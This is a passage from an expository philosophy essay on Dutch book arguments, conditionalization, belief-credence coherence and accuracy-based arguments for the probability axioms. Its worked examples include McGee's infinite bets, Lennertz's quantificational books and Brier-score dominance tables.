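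De Finetti held the first two, so he has to deny the third. A dollar is a prize of the required kind only if it is worth as much to the bettor when ticket 7 wins as when ticket 8 does. People who measure credences by bets usually take this for granted, but it is an assumption about what a person values, and it doesn't belong in a theory meant to rule out only self-defeating preferences. Anyone who drops the assumption has to choose between the betting standard and the fair infinite lottery.

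### Infinite books against everybody

If infinite books do count, they may condemn too many people. In 1999 Vann McGee described an infinite series of bets on a fair coin that costs money to someone whose credences are countably additive. Each bet has an expected value of £1 by her credences, yet together they lose £1 in every case:

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All later bets | Total |
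|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on toss 1 | £3 | −£4 | £0 | £0 | £0 | −£1 |
| on toss 2 | −£1 | £12 | −£12 | £0 | £0 | −£1 |
| on toss 3 | −£1 | £0 | £32 | −£32 | £0 | −£1 |
| never | −£1 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | −£1 |

Bet 2, for instance, loses £4 with probability 1/2 and wins £12 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is −£2 + £3 = £1. Each bet takes back what the previous one won and offers a larger prize for a longer run of heads. After any finite number of bets, she is ahead in at least one possible outcome, but after the complete series she is not ahead in any.

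McGee concluded that when there can be infinitely many bets and no limit on what a person can win, "no rational plan of action is available". Pettigrew, in his 2020 book, later rejected the betting argument for countable additivity because even the credences of someone who thinks a coin is fair are open to an infinite book. Nobody would call those credences irrational, so he concluded that being open to an infinite book can't be a sign of irrationality.

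Lopez-Wild thinks he gave up too soon. After one, two, three and four of McGee's bets, the most she can be ahead is £3, £11, £31 and £79, and this maximum grows without limit. By contrast, the man with the lottery is never down by more than a dollar, however many of the bets the bookmaker has bought. A theorem in unpublished lecture notes by the statistician David Freedman uses this difference. It allows an infinite set of bets only if the running total converges in every case and always stays within some fixed limit. By this theorem, credences are open to a Dutch book of this kind if and only if they violate countable additivity.

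So a betting test separates the two groups, but it is less clear why this should be the right test. Lopez-Wild defends the limit on the ground that any real gambler has only so much money. But no one has ever settled infinitely many bets either, and if we may ignore that, it is hard to see why we must take limited funds into account.

He also describes the restriction as requiring the expected value of the running total to approach the expected value of the whole set. McGee's bets fail this requirement, because the running total has an expected value of £1, £2, £3 and so on, while the whole series is worth −£1. But the book that costs the man with the lottery a dollar also fails it by his own credences, since he expects to lose nothing on any finite batch of tickets and a dollar on all of them. He could reasonably say that he has been shown a puzzle about infinite sets of bets, which troubles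 everybody, and not a flaw in his opinion of the lottery.

### Known chances

Under the *Principal Principle*, which David Lewis named, a person's credence in a proposition, given that its chance is *r*, should be *r*. This *conditional credence* is the credence that the proposition is true and has chance *r*, divided by the credence that it has chance *r*. The principle does not apply when the person has special information about the outcome, such as a reliable tip that somebody has fixed the race.

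Suppose a woman knows that a coin is fair, but has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails. If she pays 70 cents for a one-dollar bet on heads, her expected loss based on the actual chances is 20 cents, though she gains 30 cents if the coin lands heads. Over a thousand such bets, her expected loss is $200, and she comes out ahead only if the coin lands heads more than 700 times. That is extremely unlikely, but she could still come out ahead over any finite number of tosses.

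Pettigrew's argument replaces the sure loss with an expected one, and it also covers people who don't know what the chance is. Suppose the woman has credence 0.5 that the coin is fair, and credence 0.7 in heads given that it is. A bookmaker can offer her two bets that match these credences:

- She pays 70 cents for a one-dollar bet on heads, and gets the 70 cents back if the coin isn't fair.
- She pays 10 cents for a bet that returns 20 cents if the coin is fair.

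If the coin is fair, her expected loss on the first bet, calculated from the chances, is 20 cents, and she gains 10 cents on the second. If it isn't fair, the first bet is called off and she loses 10 cents on the second. Either way, her expected loss calculated from the chances is 10 cents. She makes both bets at the same time, so Pettigrew avoids the difficulties of the book for Reflection, where some of the bets come later.

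Vineberg doubts that an expected loss has the same force as a sure one. A sure loss suggests an inconsistency in how a person evaluates her options, because no outcome would vindicate her, whereas heads would vindicate the woman with credence 0.7. Ramsey and de Finetti also wanted bets that people could settle, and it is unclear how anyone would settle a bet on whether a coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.5. Vineberg allows that credences like the woman's may be irrational, but she thinks explaining why would require appealing to the nature of chance, about which philosophers disagree.

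By the woman's own credences, the bet on heads is fair, since 0.7 × 30 cents equals 0.3 × 70 cents. The expected loss of 20 cents appears only when we weight the outcomes by the chances. She has reason to worry about that figure if she already accepts that chances should guide her, but then she accepts most of the Principal Principle before anyone offers her a bet. A sure loss does not depend on that assumption, because it is a loss however we weight the outcomes. Pettigrew's betting example may still be a good illustration of what goes wrong when somebody ignores the chances, but it is a poor argument against a person who sees no reason to follow them.

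### Plans for responding to evidence

The last condition is *conditionalization*, a rule for changing credences. Under this rule, if a person learns a proposition for certain and learns nothing else, her new credence in any claim should equal her old credence in that claim given that proposition.

On Monday evening a woman has credence 0.5 that her barometer will fall overnight, and credence 0.35 that the barometer will fall and it will rain on Tuesday. Her credence in rain given a fall is therefore 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. But she plans to have a credence of only 0.5 in rain if she finds that the barometer has fallen. Her credences on Monday obey the axioms, and so will her credences on Tuesday. No finite set of bets made only at Monday's prices, or only at Tuesday's, guarantees her a loss.

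A bookmaker who can trade on both days does better. David Lewis devised the method, which Paul Teller published in 1973. On Monday the bookmaker sells her three bets:

1. For 35 cents, a bet that returns $1 if the barometer falls and it rains.
2. For 35 cents, a bet that returns 70 cents if the barometer doesn't fall.
3. For 10 cents, a bet that returns 20 cents if the barometer falls.

All three prices match her credences, and she pays 80 cents in total. If the barometer has fallen by Tuesday morning, he buys a one-dollar bet on rain from her for 50 cents, which is then her fair price.

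| | No fall | Fall, then rain | Fall, no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid on Monday | −$0.80 | −$0.80 | −$0.80 |
| Bet 1 returns | $0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Bet 2 returns | $0.70 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 3 returns | $0 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Received on Tuesday | none | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Owed on Tuesday's bet | none | −$1.00 | $0 |
| Net result | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The first two bets amount to a bet on rain at 70 cents, refunded if the barometer doesn't fall. If it falls, he buys the bet back for 20 cents less than she paid. The third bet spreads his profit so that he also makes money if the barometer doesn't fall. Her loss is the gap between her conditional credence and her planned credence, multiplied by her credence in the evidence, which here is 0.2 × 0.5. If she planned to be more confident than 0.7, he would reverse the bets.

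De Bona and Staffel (2021) get the same result with one fewer bet in *Updating Incoherent Credences*. In the woman's case, a single bet that costs 25 cents and returns 50 cents if the barometer doesn't fall can replace the second and third bets. Their example shows how easily somebody might adopt such a plan. A person has credence 0.8 in B and 0.4 in "A and B", and plans to have credence 0.4 in A after learning B. This person has ruled out the cases in which B is false but forgotten to scale up the others, which should bring the credence in A to 0.5. The mistake costs eight cents for every dollar staked.

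The fault in the woman's plan looks similar to what Armendt called a divided mind. On Monday she will pay 70 cents for a bet on rain that is called off unless the barometer falls, and she already intends to sell the bet for 50 cents if the barometer does fall. Vineberg agrees that there is a tension here, but thinks it resembles ordinary inconsistency less than breaking the axioms does. The 70 cents reflects what the woman thinks on Monday and the 50 cents what she will think on Tuesday, so she never holds both prices at once.

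The book also depends on her learning exactly one member of a partition, in this case either that the barometer fell or that it didn't. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that without this assumption, people who conditionalize can be bookable too. Suppose a coin is under one of three cups, and a woman has credence 1/3 in each. A friend who knows where it is will tell her either "left or middle" or "middle or right", and both are true if the coin is in the middle. Conditionalizing on either statement raises her credence in the middle cup to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy a one-dollar bet on the middle cup from her for 33 cents beforehand and sell it back afterwards for 50.

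She can avoid this by conditionalizing on a fuller description of her evidence, which is that her friend *said* "left or middle". If he chooses at random when both answers are true, her credence in the middle cup stays at 1/3. But people sometimes can't tell exactly what their evidence is, and philosophers disagree about whether the rule, or the argument for it, still holds in those cases.

### Changes of mind that nobody planned

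Bas van Fraassen pointed out a larger gap in 1989. The bookmaker has to sell the first three bets on Monday, before the woman sees the barometer, and to choose them he has to know what her credence in rain will be on Tuesday if it falls. Suppose she has no plan, and he guesses 0.5. If the barometer falls and her credence turns out to be 0.9, she won't sell him the last bet for less than 90 cents. She has then paid 80 cents and received $1.10, so she makes 30 cents. Had he reversed Monday's bets, he would have lost money if her credence had turned out to be 0.5.

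The Dutch book therefore detects only bad plans. If two women move from a conditional credence of 0.7 to a credence of 0.5, and only one of them planned to, only she can be booked. De Bona and Staffel add that someone who plans to conditionalize and then fails to do so can't be booked either.

The bookmaker can close part of the gap if the woman isn't committed to a plan but has a definite credence on Monday that she will move to 0.5. He can then insure himself with a side bet that pays him if she does something else. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument doesn't require her to have such a credence. The argument shows at most that she shouldn't expect, with a fixed probability, to depart from conditionalization in a particular way.

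Whether the test misses any incoherence here depends on how we judge unplanned changes of mind. The woman may remember during the night that her barometer often falls before dry days, and decide that 0.7 was careless. Jeffrey, who extended conditionalization to uncertain evidence, allowed people to revise their conditional credences, and critics of the rule complain that it would otherwise be unreasonably rigid. Or she may wake up with a credence of 0.5 for no reason. That seems irrational, but the bookmaker can't exploit it any more than he can exploit the sensible revision. The inconsistency is also hard to find, since her credences obey the axioms on both Monday and Tuesday, and there is nothing odd in itself about being more confident of rain on one day than on the next. To criticise her, we have to say what counts as a good reason for changing one's mind, and we can't tell from her betting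 prices on the two days whether she had one.

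## Conflicts between credences and other attitudes

Besides credences, people have outright beliefs, with no number attached, as well as intentions, hopes and opinions about their own evidence. Philosophers who study rationality often call a person incoherent if any of these attitudes clash, for instance if she intends to catch a train, believes she must leave now to catch it, and intends to stay at home. We can use "incoherent" in the same wide sense here, so someone whose credences obey the probability axioms may still be incoherent because they clash with something else she thinks.

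### Three people whose bets are in order

A woman has lent her brother money. Her credence that he will repay it is 0.3 and her credence that he won't is 0.7, yet she also believes outright that he will, and sincerely says so if a friend asks. She prices bets by the credence rule, so she will pay 30 cents for a one-dollar bet that he repays her and 70 cents for one that he doesn't. These prices obey the probability axioms, so she is not bookable. Her outright belief doesn't affect the prices, so they cannot reveal that it conflicts with her credence.

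The second case is a lottery that Henry Kyburg made famous around 1960. There are 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. A woman has credence 0.999 that each ticket will lose, and all her other credences about the lottery match the chances. She also believes outright, of each ticket, that it will lose, and believes that some ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true. But if a bookmaker sells her, for 99.9 cents each, bets that pay $1 if a given ticket loses, and she buys one for every ticket, she pays $999, wins 999 of the bets, and breaks even.

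In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip describes Fabian, who thinks that most women find him extremely attractive. Fabian knows of research showing that people like him overestimate their appeal, and the women he approaches often ask him to leave them alone. When he reflects, he admits that his evidence is lousy. He then drives his sports car with the stereo turned up until he stops thinking about it.

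Suppose Fabian has a credence of 0.9 that he is attractive and a credence of 0.95 that his evidence supports a credence of at most 0.2 that he is attractive. Suppose also that all his credences obey the probability axioms. He will pay 90 cents for a one-dollar bet on the first claim and 95 cents for a one-dollar bet on the second. He could win both bets and gain 15 cents, because an attractive man may have poor evidence that he is attractive. By the converse Dutch book theorem, no finite set of bets at his prices guarantees him a loss.

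### The proposed conditions

Each of these people violates a condition that some philosophers would add to the axioms. The first condition is a *threshold* linking belief and credence. On this view, a person should believe a claim outright if and only if her credence in it is above some high number, such as 0.99. The credence of the woman with the brother is far below that number.

The second condition is that a person's outright beliefs should be consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. The woman with the lottery violates it only because she obeys the first condition. For each ticket, her credence that it will lose is above 0.99, so the threshold requires her to believe that it will. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't help, because the problem returns in a lottery with more than 10,000 tickets. If we required a credence of 1, people could believe outright only what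 they were certain of.

Kyburg kept the threshold and rejected the principle that a person who may accept each of two claims may also accept their conjunction. On his view, the woman may believe each of the 1,001 claims as long as she doesn't believe the single claim that they are all true. The principle he rejected is the belief counterpart of the package principle for bets. Many other philosophers give up the threshold instead and say that the right attitude to a very likely claim is just to consider it very likely.

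The inconsistency in the lottery is also unusual because it requires a large set of beliefs. Suppose a woman's credences obey the axioms and she believes only claims in which her credence is above 0.99. If some of her beliefs are inconsistent with each other, at least one of them is false in every possible case, so her credences in their negations must add up to at least 1. Each of those credences is below 0.01, so the inconsistent set must have more than 100 members. She can't, for example, believe both a claim and its negation. It is least clear that anything is wrong when the inconsistent set is this large, so the lottery is weak evidence that betting behaviour fails to reveal a real fault.

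Fabian violates what Worsnip calls *inter-level coherence*, a ban on holding attitudes that one judges one's evidence not to support. Field's *Embracing Incoherence* discusses a related rule, the Enkratic Principle, which requires a person either to have the attitudes she believes she ought to have or to give up the belief that she ought to have them.

Field thinks that rationality sometimes requires us to break this rule. Suppose a student takes a logic course from a *dialetheist*, someone who holds that some contradictions are true, and so acquires good but misleading evidence that she ought to believe certain contradictions. According to Field, she should follow her evidence and believe that she ought to believe them. But if rationality forbids believing contradictions, she should also not believe them.

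Field adds that incoherence can be useful. Billy and Sanjay each spend a night reading conspiracy forums, and in the morning each reads a BBC report that contradicts his new beliefs. Billy dismisses the report, which restores his coherence. Sanjay believes it, notices the conflict and is puzzled. Sanjay is better off because his puzzlement gives him a reason to re-examine his beliefs.

None of this excuses Fabian, who has no misleading evidence about how to form beliefs and deals with his puzzlement by going for a drive. But if Field is right, someone can violate the ban without being irrational, so even a perfect test for this kind of incoherence would not be a test for irrationality.

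Cases like the logic student's also cause trouble for the popular view that attitudes are incoherent when the evidence could not support them all at once. Misleading evidence might support both a belief and the belief that one shouldn't hold it. Rosa, in *Coherence and Knowability*, suggests instead that incoherent attitudes cannot all be knowledge. If Fabian knew that his evidence didn't support his opinion of himself, then the evidence really wouldn't support that opinion, so the opinion wouldn't be knowledge. Like the betting test, this proposal treats a guaranteed failure as the sign of incoherence, but the failure is a lack of knowledge rather than a loss of money.

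### Worsnip's test

Fabian can keep both of his attitudes only by not thinking about them together. Worsnip builds a general account of incoherence on this observation. A set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if, by the nature of those attitudes, anyone who has them is disposed to give up at least one under *full transparency*. This means knowing, and consciously believing, that one has all of them. It does not require realising that one is breaking a rule.

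Worsnip points out that if Fabian said that all his evidence was against his being attractive but that he was attractive anyway, he would sound as if he were joking. The woman with the brother would sound much the same if she said that he was going to repay her but probably wouldn't. In the lottery case, however, someone can go through all 1,001 beliefs, notice that one must be false and still believe them all, as Kyburg thought we may. So Worsnip's test probably classes the first two people as incoherent but not the third, which seems right.

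Worsnip's test can also be applied to credences alone. He leaves open whether breaking the probability axioms is always incoherent in his sense, and his test and the betting test each count some credences as incoherent that the other does not. The woman wondering about a stranger's height is safe from Dutch books if she prices bets by expected utility. But if she noticed that she was more confident that he was over six feet tall than that he was over five, she would surely change one of those credences. The student with credence 0.5 in a formula that is in fact a logical truth can be fully aware of that credence and see no reason to change it, even though she is open to a Dutch book if she prices bets by the credence rule.

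The hardest case for Worsnip is weakness of will. People can see clearly that they ought to do something and still not intend to do it, so this combination of attitudes seems to persist under full transparency. Worsnip replies that incoherence comes in degrees, and that anyone who believes she ought to act has some disposition to intend to, though other things can block that disposition.

Worsnip doubts that a dialetheist who knowingly claims to believe both a claim and its negation really believes both. He thinks part of what distinguishes a belief from a hope or a supposition is that people give up a belief when they are fully aware of such a conflict. De Finetti's definition likewise implied that people can be wrong about their own credences. Worsnip leaves much more room for incoherence than de Finetti, because people often aren't fully aware of their attitudes.

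In *What (in)coherence is not*, Fink objects that some combinations of attitudes disappear as soon as a person becomes aware of them. Suppose a man intends to fix his car but has no belief that he intends to. To become fully aware of this, he would have to believe that he intends to fix the car, and he would then no longer have that combination of attitudes. We therefore can't ask whether he would keep the combination under full transparency.

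This man seems coherent, but the same difficulty arises for people who may not be. Fink imagines someone who believes a claim, and believes that if he believes it then he believes that he believes it, but doesn't believe that he believes it. He has apparently failed to draw an obvious conclusion, and the test cannot show whether he is incoherent.

Fink considers two repairs. We could stipulate that attitudes nobody can become aware of are never incoherent, but then we would be calling this man coherent without giving a reason. Or we could use a thinner notion of awareness that doesn't involve belief. The man with the car could then be aware of his intention without believing that he had it. But this state is so odd that he would presumably be disposed to leave it, so he would count as incoherent under the test. Everyone would then need a belief about each of their attitudes to be coherent,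 which is absurd.

Fink's objection seems to succeed against Worsnip's account as a definition of incoherence. It weakens the results for Fabian and the woman with the brother much less, because both can become aware of their attitudes without thereby changing them.

### Whether there is one kind of failure to detect

The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that lists of coherence conditions pick out a single kind of failure. She describes a man who believes that the *New York Times* has reported something and that there is no reason to distrust the report, but who doesn't believe what it reported even after considering the question. He seems irrational in much the same way as Fabian, though he violates none of the usual coherence conditions. His beliefs are consistent, the report doesn't logically imply that the story is true, and he may have no opinion about what his evidence supports.

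Other people break a rule without seeming irrational in this way. One of her examples is a man who believes both a claim and its negation but has no way to discover that he holds the second belief, so he finds no contradiction however carefully he examines his own mind.

Lasonen-Aarnio proposes instead that incoherent people show bad dispositions. An airport guard who ignores a convincing fake bomb lets nothing dangerous through, but whatever made him ignore it would also make him ignore a real one. Similarly, someone who believes that her evidence is against a claim but is no less confident of it as a result shows a disposition that will lead her badly astray whenever such a belief is true. How bad this looks depends on how obvious the neglected reason is, so no sharp line separates incoherence from other ways of responding badly to reasons.

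The betting test could miss the fault of the man with the newspaper, just as it misses Fabian's. He might be certain that the paper printed the story and have credence 0.5 that the story is true, which is consistent with the axioms. If Lasonen-Aarnio is right, there may be no complete list of further conditions that we could add to the axioms to catch every such case.

### Attitudes that have nothing to do with each other

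Even a complete list would only say which attitudes clash. Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence* (2025), argue that attitudes can be free of clashes without being coherent. They compare sets of beliefs like these:

| Beliefs | Relation between them |
|---|---|
| It is raining. If it is raining, the streets are wet. The streets are wet. | they fit together |
| It is raining. If it is raining, the streets are wet. The streets are not wet. | they clash |
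| It is raining. If you drop an egg, it will break. Washington is the US capital. | neither |

Most recent work treats coherence as the mere absence of incoherence, which puts the first and third sets in the same class. Fogal and Risberg compare this with Schopenhauer's view that pleasure is only the removal of pain. Just as some experiences are neither pleasant nor painful, some attitudes neither fit together nor clash.

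They propose that attitudes cohere when some of them support others and are incoherent when some of them oppose others. Attitudes can cohere in this sense even if none of them is good to have. Someone might intend to hurt himself, believe that he can do so only by hurting somebody else, and intend to hurt somebody else. These attitudes cohere, though he may have no good reason for any of them.

A defender of the standard view can say that a weaker kind of coherence requires only that nothing clashes. Fogal and Risberg reply that we would still need an account of the stronger kind. They expect that account to resemble the correct account of incoherence, since opposites such as tall and short usually involve the same underlying quantity. A theory that explains only clashes therefore probably explains them incorrectly.

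The probability axioms also don't require attitudes to support each other. A person with credence 0.9 in each of the three unrelated claims is as safe from a Dutch book as someone whose high credences support one another. So if Fogal and Risberg are right about coherence, betting with someone can't establish that she is coherent. But betting doesn't miss any incoherence in this case, because the unrelated beliefs aren't incoherent. The further argument about opposites counts against using Dutch books to explain what incoherence is, but a test can reliably detect clashes without explaining them.

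### Reducing belief to credence

A defender of the betting view can deny that outright beliefs are attitudes separate from credences. Lennertz observes in *A Dutch Book Theorem for Quantificational Credences* that many theorists want to reduce beliefs to credences of some kind, perhaps to credences above a threshold. If believing a claim outright just *is* having a credence above 0.99 in it, the woman with the brother doesn't believe that he will repay her, whatever she tells her friends. The woman with the lottery has only credences that match the chances, and we merely call 1,001 of them beliefs. This reply will seem natural to a defender who already holds that credences differ only if the difference would show in some choice.

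The reduction of outright belief to confidence is less convincing as an account of what people believe. Many people who hold one ticket in a large lottery won't say outright that it will lose. Yet they will say outright that their team won last night if they read it in a newspaper, even though newspapers get more than one score in a million wrong. Outright belief seems to depend on the kind of evidence a person has as well as on how confident she is.

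The reduction also makes Fabian's case harder to dismiss. If his belief about his evidence is just a high credence, then both clashing attitudes are credences. They obey the axioms, and no finite Dutch book reveals the conflict. The defender could still reply that Fabian is merely bad at following evidence, not incoherent, like the woman who knows that a coin is fair and has credence 0.7 in heads. But that woman might see no connection between chance and credence, whereas Fabian avoids thinking about his evidence because he sees that it matters.

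### New kinds of bet

The defender can design bets for other attitudes instead of reducing them to credences. Lennertz does this for what he calls *quantificational credences*, such as Snoopy's thought that each human is somewhat likely to adopt him. This thought commits Snoopy, once he learns that someone is human, to having some confidence that she will adopt him. It is neither a credence that every human will adopt him, since he knows that not all of them will, nor a set of credences about particular people, since he has never heard of most of them.

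Lennertz proposes that it should be possible to fill in the rest of a person's beliefs and credences, without changing those she has, in a way that fits her quantificational credences. Charlie Brown violates this condition. He thinks that each attempt to kick a football to the moon is 5% likely to succeed, but that the present attempt, which he knows to be an attempt, is 99% likely to succeed. If his credence that it will fail is 1%, his ordinary credences about it obey the probability axioms, and ordinary bets on it at the corresponding prices will not reveal the conflict.

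A *quantificational bet* covers every object of a given kind. For each attempt, Charlie receives $5 and owes $100 if the attempt succeeds. He also pays $99 for an ordinary bet that returns $100 if the present attempt succeeds. On the present attempt, the two bets have these results:

| | It succeeds | It fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bet | $1 | −$99 |
| Quantificational bet | −$95 | $5 |
| Total | −$94 | −$94 |

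This isn't yet a Dutch book, because the quantificational bet also covers his other attempts. If 19 of those fail, he receives another $95 and finishes $1 ahead. The bookmaker therefore sells him a second quantificational bet on the same terms, covering every attempt except the present one. The results of the other attempts now cancel, and Charlie loses $94 whatever happens.

The method also works when nobody can say in advance where the conflict will appear. Suppose Linus thinks that each of his team's games is 1% likely to be a win, but also that three of the games are each 50% likely to be wins, though he hasn't settled which three. Once he has chosen three games to bet on at the higher price, the bookmaker picks one of them, cancels all the bets on the others and takes $49 from him. Lennertz proves that everyone who violates the condition is vulnerable to a book of this kind.

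The theorem needs a special notion of a sure loss. The bookmaker calls off a quantificational bet if the bettor learns anything besides which objects belong to the kind, since other evidence might give the bettor good reason to change her mind. Lennertz replies that the delay only lets her find out which objects the bet is about, and that the conflict already exists when she makes the bet. He claims only that if other Dutch book theorems support their conditions, his theorem supports the new one.

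### A price for outright belief

Lennertz's bets have definite prices because a quantificational credence has a numerical value. An outright belief has no such value, so anyone constructing a Dutch book against the woman with the brother has to decide how much her belief would justify her in paying for a bet.

Suppose that believing a claim justifies paying up to 99 cents for a one-dollar bet on it. The woman pays 99 cents for a bet that her brother will repay her, sells the same bet for 30 cents because of her credence, and loses 69 cents whether or not he repays her. But the woman with the lottery avoids a loss. If she pays 99 cents per ticket to bet that it will lose, she spends $990 in total and collects $999.

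Betting does expose her inconsistency if we suppose that a belief justifies paying the full dollar, because she then pays $1,000 for the same bets and loses a dollar. Someone who buys a one-dollar bet for a dollar on everything she believes loses a dollar for each false belief, so she is certain to lose if and only if her beliefs are inconsistent. But at this price, anyone who believes something outright with a credence of 0.999 can also buy a bet on it for a dollar and sell it for 99.9 cents, for a sure loss of a tenth of a cent. A test that uses this price to detect inconsistent beliefs would therefore also count everyone who believes anything without being certain of it as incoherent.

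The first price is the threshold condition expressed as a bet, and the second treats belief as certainty. In each case, we have to decide how belief and credence should be related before we can construct the book. A book against Fabian has the same weakness. If his credence that he is attractive justified him in buying a bet on it for 90 cents, and his belief that his evidence supports a credence of at most 0.2 justified him in selling the same bet for 20 cents, he would lose 70 cents. But someone who doubts that Fabian's credences have to match his opinion of his evidence will also doubt that this opinion justifies the sale.

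## Tests by accuracy and by distance from coherence

A test without prices would avoid these decisions about what each attitude is worth. Credences can be closer to the truth or further from it whether or not anyone bets on them, and many philosophers now argue for the probability axioms on that basis. Their arguments concern credences that are "incoherent" in the narrow sense of violating the axioms.

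### The Brier score

The usual measure of inaccuracy is the *Brier score*. We count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, square the difference between that number and the person's credence in each proposition, and add up the squares. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Credences are *accuracy-dominated* if some alternative credences in the same propositions have a lower score in every possible case.

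Cináed, with his credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, is safe from Dutch books if he bets by the expected-utility rule. But his credences are accuracy-dominated:

| Credences in rain and in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 (Cináed's credences) | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
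| 0.75 and 0.25 (his betting quotients) | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |

With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, he would be closer to the truth whatever the weather. His own betting quotients don't dominate his credences, since they score worse if the day is dry.

### Why dominated credences are bookable

De Finetti proved that credences used as prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they avoid Brier dominance. According to Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* (2022), de Finetti thought of the Brier score as a practical penalty, which a person might pay in something like lottery tickets. James Joyce, who introduced the modern accuracy argument in 1998, treats it as a measure of inaccuracy.

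A little algebra shows why the two conditions go together. Write *c* for a person's credence in a proposition, *v* for its truth value (1 or 0), and *d* for the amount by which an alternative credence is higher than hers. Switching to the alternative improves her score on that proposition by

(*c* − *v*)² − (*c* + *d* − *v*)² = 2*d*(*v* − *c*) − *d*²

The quantity *d*(*v* − *c*) is also the profit of a bookmaker who buys from her, at the price set by the credence rule, a bet with stake *d*. (If *d* is negative, he sells her the bet.) Adding up over all the propositions gives

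*improvement in score = 2 × bookmaker's profit − sum of the d² terms*

If the alternative dominates her credences, the improvement is positive in every case, and so is the bookmaker's profit. The differences between the two sets of credences are therefore the stakes of a Dutch book, as in de Finetti's geometric picture. For Cináed, both differences are 0.1, so the bookmaker buys two bets from him that pay ten cents each, one on rain and one on no rain.

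The reasoning also works in reverse. If we shrink all the stakes in a Dutch book by the same factor, the profit shrinks in proportion, but the squares of the stakes shrink faster. With small enough stakes, moving each credence by the corresponding stake therefore improves accuracy in every case, so the new credences dominate the original ones.

The accuracy test and the betting test therefore agree about every set of credences, provided people price bets by the credence rule. The accuracy test has the advantage when they don't. Joachim, who refuses to gamble, has credence 0.6 that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, and credence 0.3 that she is an astrophysicist. He would do better with 0.45 in each:

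| Sarah is | Joachim's score | Score with 0.45 in each |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.65 | 0.605 |
| an astrophysicist only | 0.85 | 0.505 |
| not an astrophysicist | 0.45 | 0.405 |

The woman who has credence 0.5 that a stranger is over six feet tall and 0.45 that he is over five feet would improve her score, whatever his height, by changing both to 0.475. Christensen's beings without preferences could also have dominated credences, even though they have no reason to bet.

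The agreement also means that the dispute about which cases count as possible applies to the accuracy test. A student with credence 0.5 in a formula that is a logical truth would be closer to the truth with credence 1. Her credence is dominated if we count only cases in which the formula is true, but not if we include a case in which it is false.

### The choice of score

The verdict on Cináed depends on squaring the gaps. The *absolute-value score* adds them instead, which gives him 0.6 if it rains and 1.4 if it is dry. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 get the same scores, and no other pair of credences between 0 and 1 beats his in both cases.

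Incoherent credences can even do better than coherent ones under the absolute-value score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three propositions, exactly one of which is true. Credences of 1/3 in each have an absolute-value score of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3, while credences of 0 in each have a score of 1, so the incoherent credences dominate the coherent ones. Under the Brier score, the coherent credences do better, scoring 2/3 while the incoherent ones score 1. Anyone who argues for the probability axioms from accuracy must therefore explain what is wrong with the absolute-value score.

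One complaint about the absolute-value score is that it rewards exaggeration. If a coherent person has credence 0.6 in a claim, she expects that credence to have an inaccuracy of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. She expects a credence of 1 to have an inaccuracy of only 0.4, so on this measure she should want to be certain of anything she thinks more likely than not. Under the Brier score, she expects 0.24 from her own credence and 0.4 from certainty. A score is *strictly proper* if every coherent person expects her own credences to do better than any alternative. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so are many others. Under any strictly proper score that is also continuous and adds up the inaccuracies of the separate credences, incoherent credences are dominated and coherent ones are not.

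But the definition of a strictly proper score protects only coherent people, and someone who doubts the axioms will ask why. In 2009 Joyce defended a related protection, that no acceptable score should make coherent credences dominated. He reasoned that any coherent credences could match the objective chances, and that somebody who knew only those chances would be right to adopt them. The Encyclopedia describes an objection in which a mischievous God tells someone that certain incoherent credences are the only rational response to her evidence. If we trusted him, the same reasoning would protect those credences. Replying that no incoherent credences could be rational would assume what the argument was supposed to establish.

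Joyce's 1998 argument instead required that, if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them be strictly less inaccurate. Patrick Maher pointed out in 2002 that Joyce's reasons show only that the halfway set should be no more inaccurate, and that the dominance argument fails under this weaker condition.

Ramsey says that if a person is going to have the same confidence about every yellow toadstool, it is generally best for her credence that each is unwholesome to equal the proportion that are. Robert Williams and Pettigrew infer that if someone must have the same credence in several propositions, the most accurate credence is the proportion of them that are true. With one truth among three propositions, that is 1/3. This condition excludes the absolute-value score, which makes 0 the most accurate credence in that case. If we also assume that scores are continuous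 and that total inaccuracy is the sum of the inaccuracies of individual credences, the condition allows all and only the strictly proper scores.

This seems the best of these defences, because it relies only on the proportion of truths, not on anyone's rationality. But a supporter of the absolute-value score could reply that a person with credence 0 in all three propositions is exactly right about two of them, and ask why matching a proportion is better.

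### Accuracy as average success in betting

Another way to justify a score is by how well credences guide decisions. Ben Levinstein, building on work by Mark Schervish, proposed judging a credence by the results of the decisions it would lead to, averaged over many possible decisions.

A simple betting case yields the Brier score. Suppose a woman has credence 0.6 in a claim, and somebody offers her a one-dollar bet on it at a random price between 0 and a dollar. She buys if the price is below 60 cents. If the claim is true, she misses a profitable bet 40 per cent of the time, and the average profit she misses is 20 cents, so her average shortfall is eight cents, or half of 0.4² dollars. If the claim is false, she buys a losing bet 60 per cent of the time at an average price of 30 cents, so her average loss is 18 cents, or half of 0.6² dollars. In both cases, her Brier score for the claim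 is twice her average shortfall, in dollars, compared with someone who knew the truth.

This is a good reason for someone who bets by the credence rule to care about the Brier score, but it gives us no grounds for criticising Cináed. If he prices bets by expected utility, his average shortfall depends on the score of his betting quotients, and no alternative quotients score better in both cases. To criticise him for inaccuracy, we have to say that closeness to the truth matters apart from its effects on his bets.

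### The number that stands for truth

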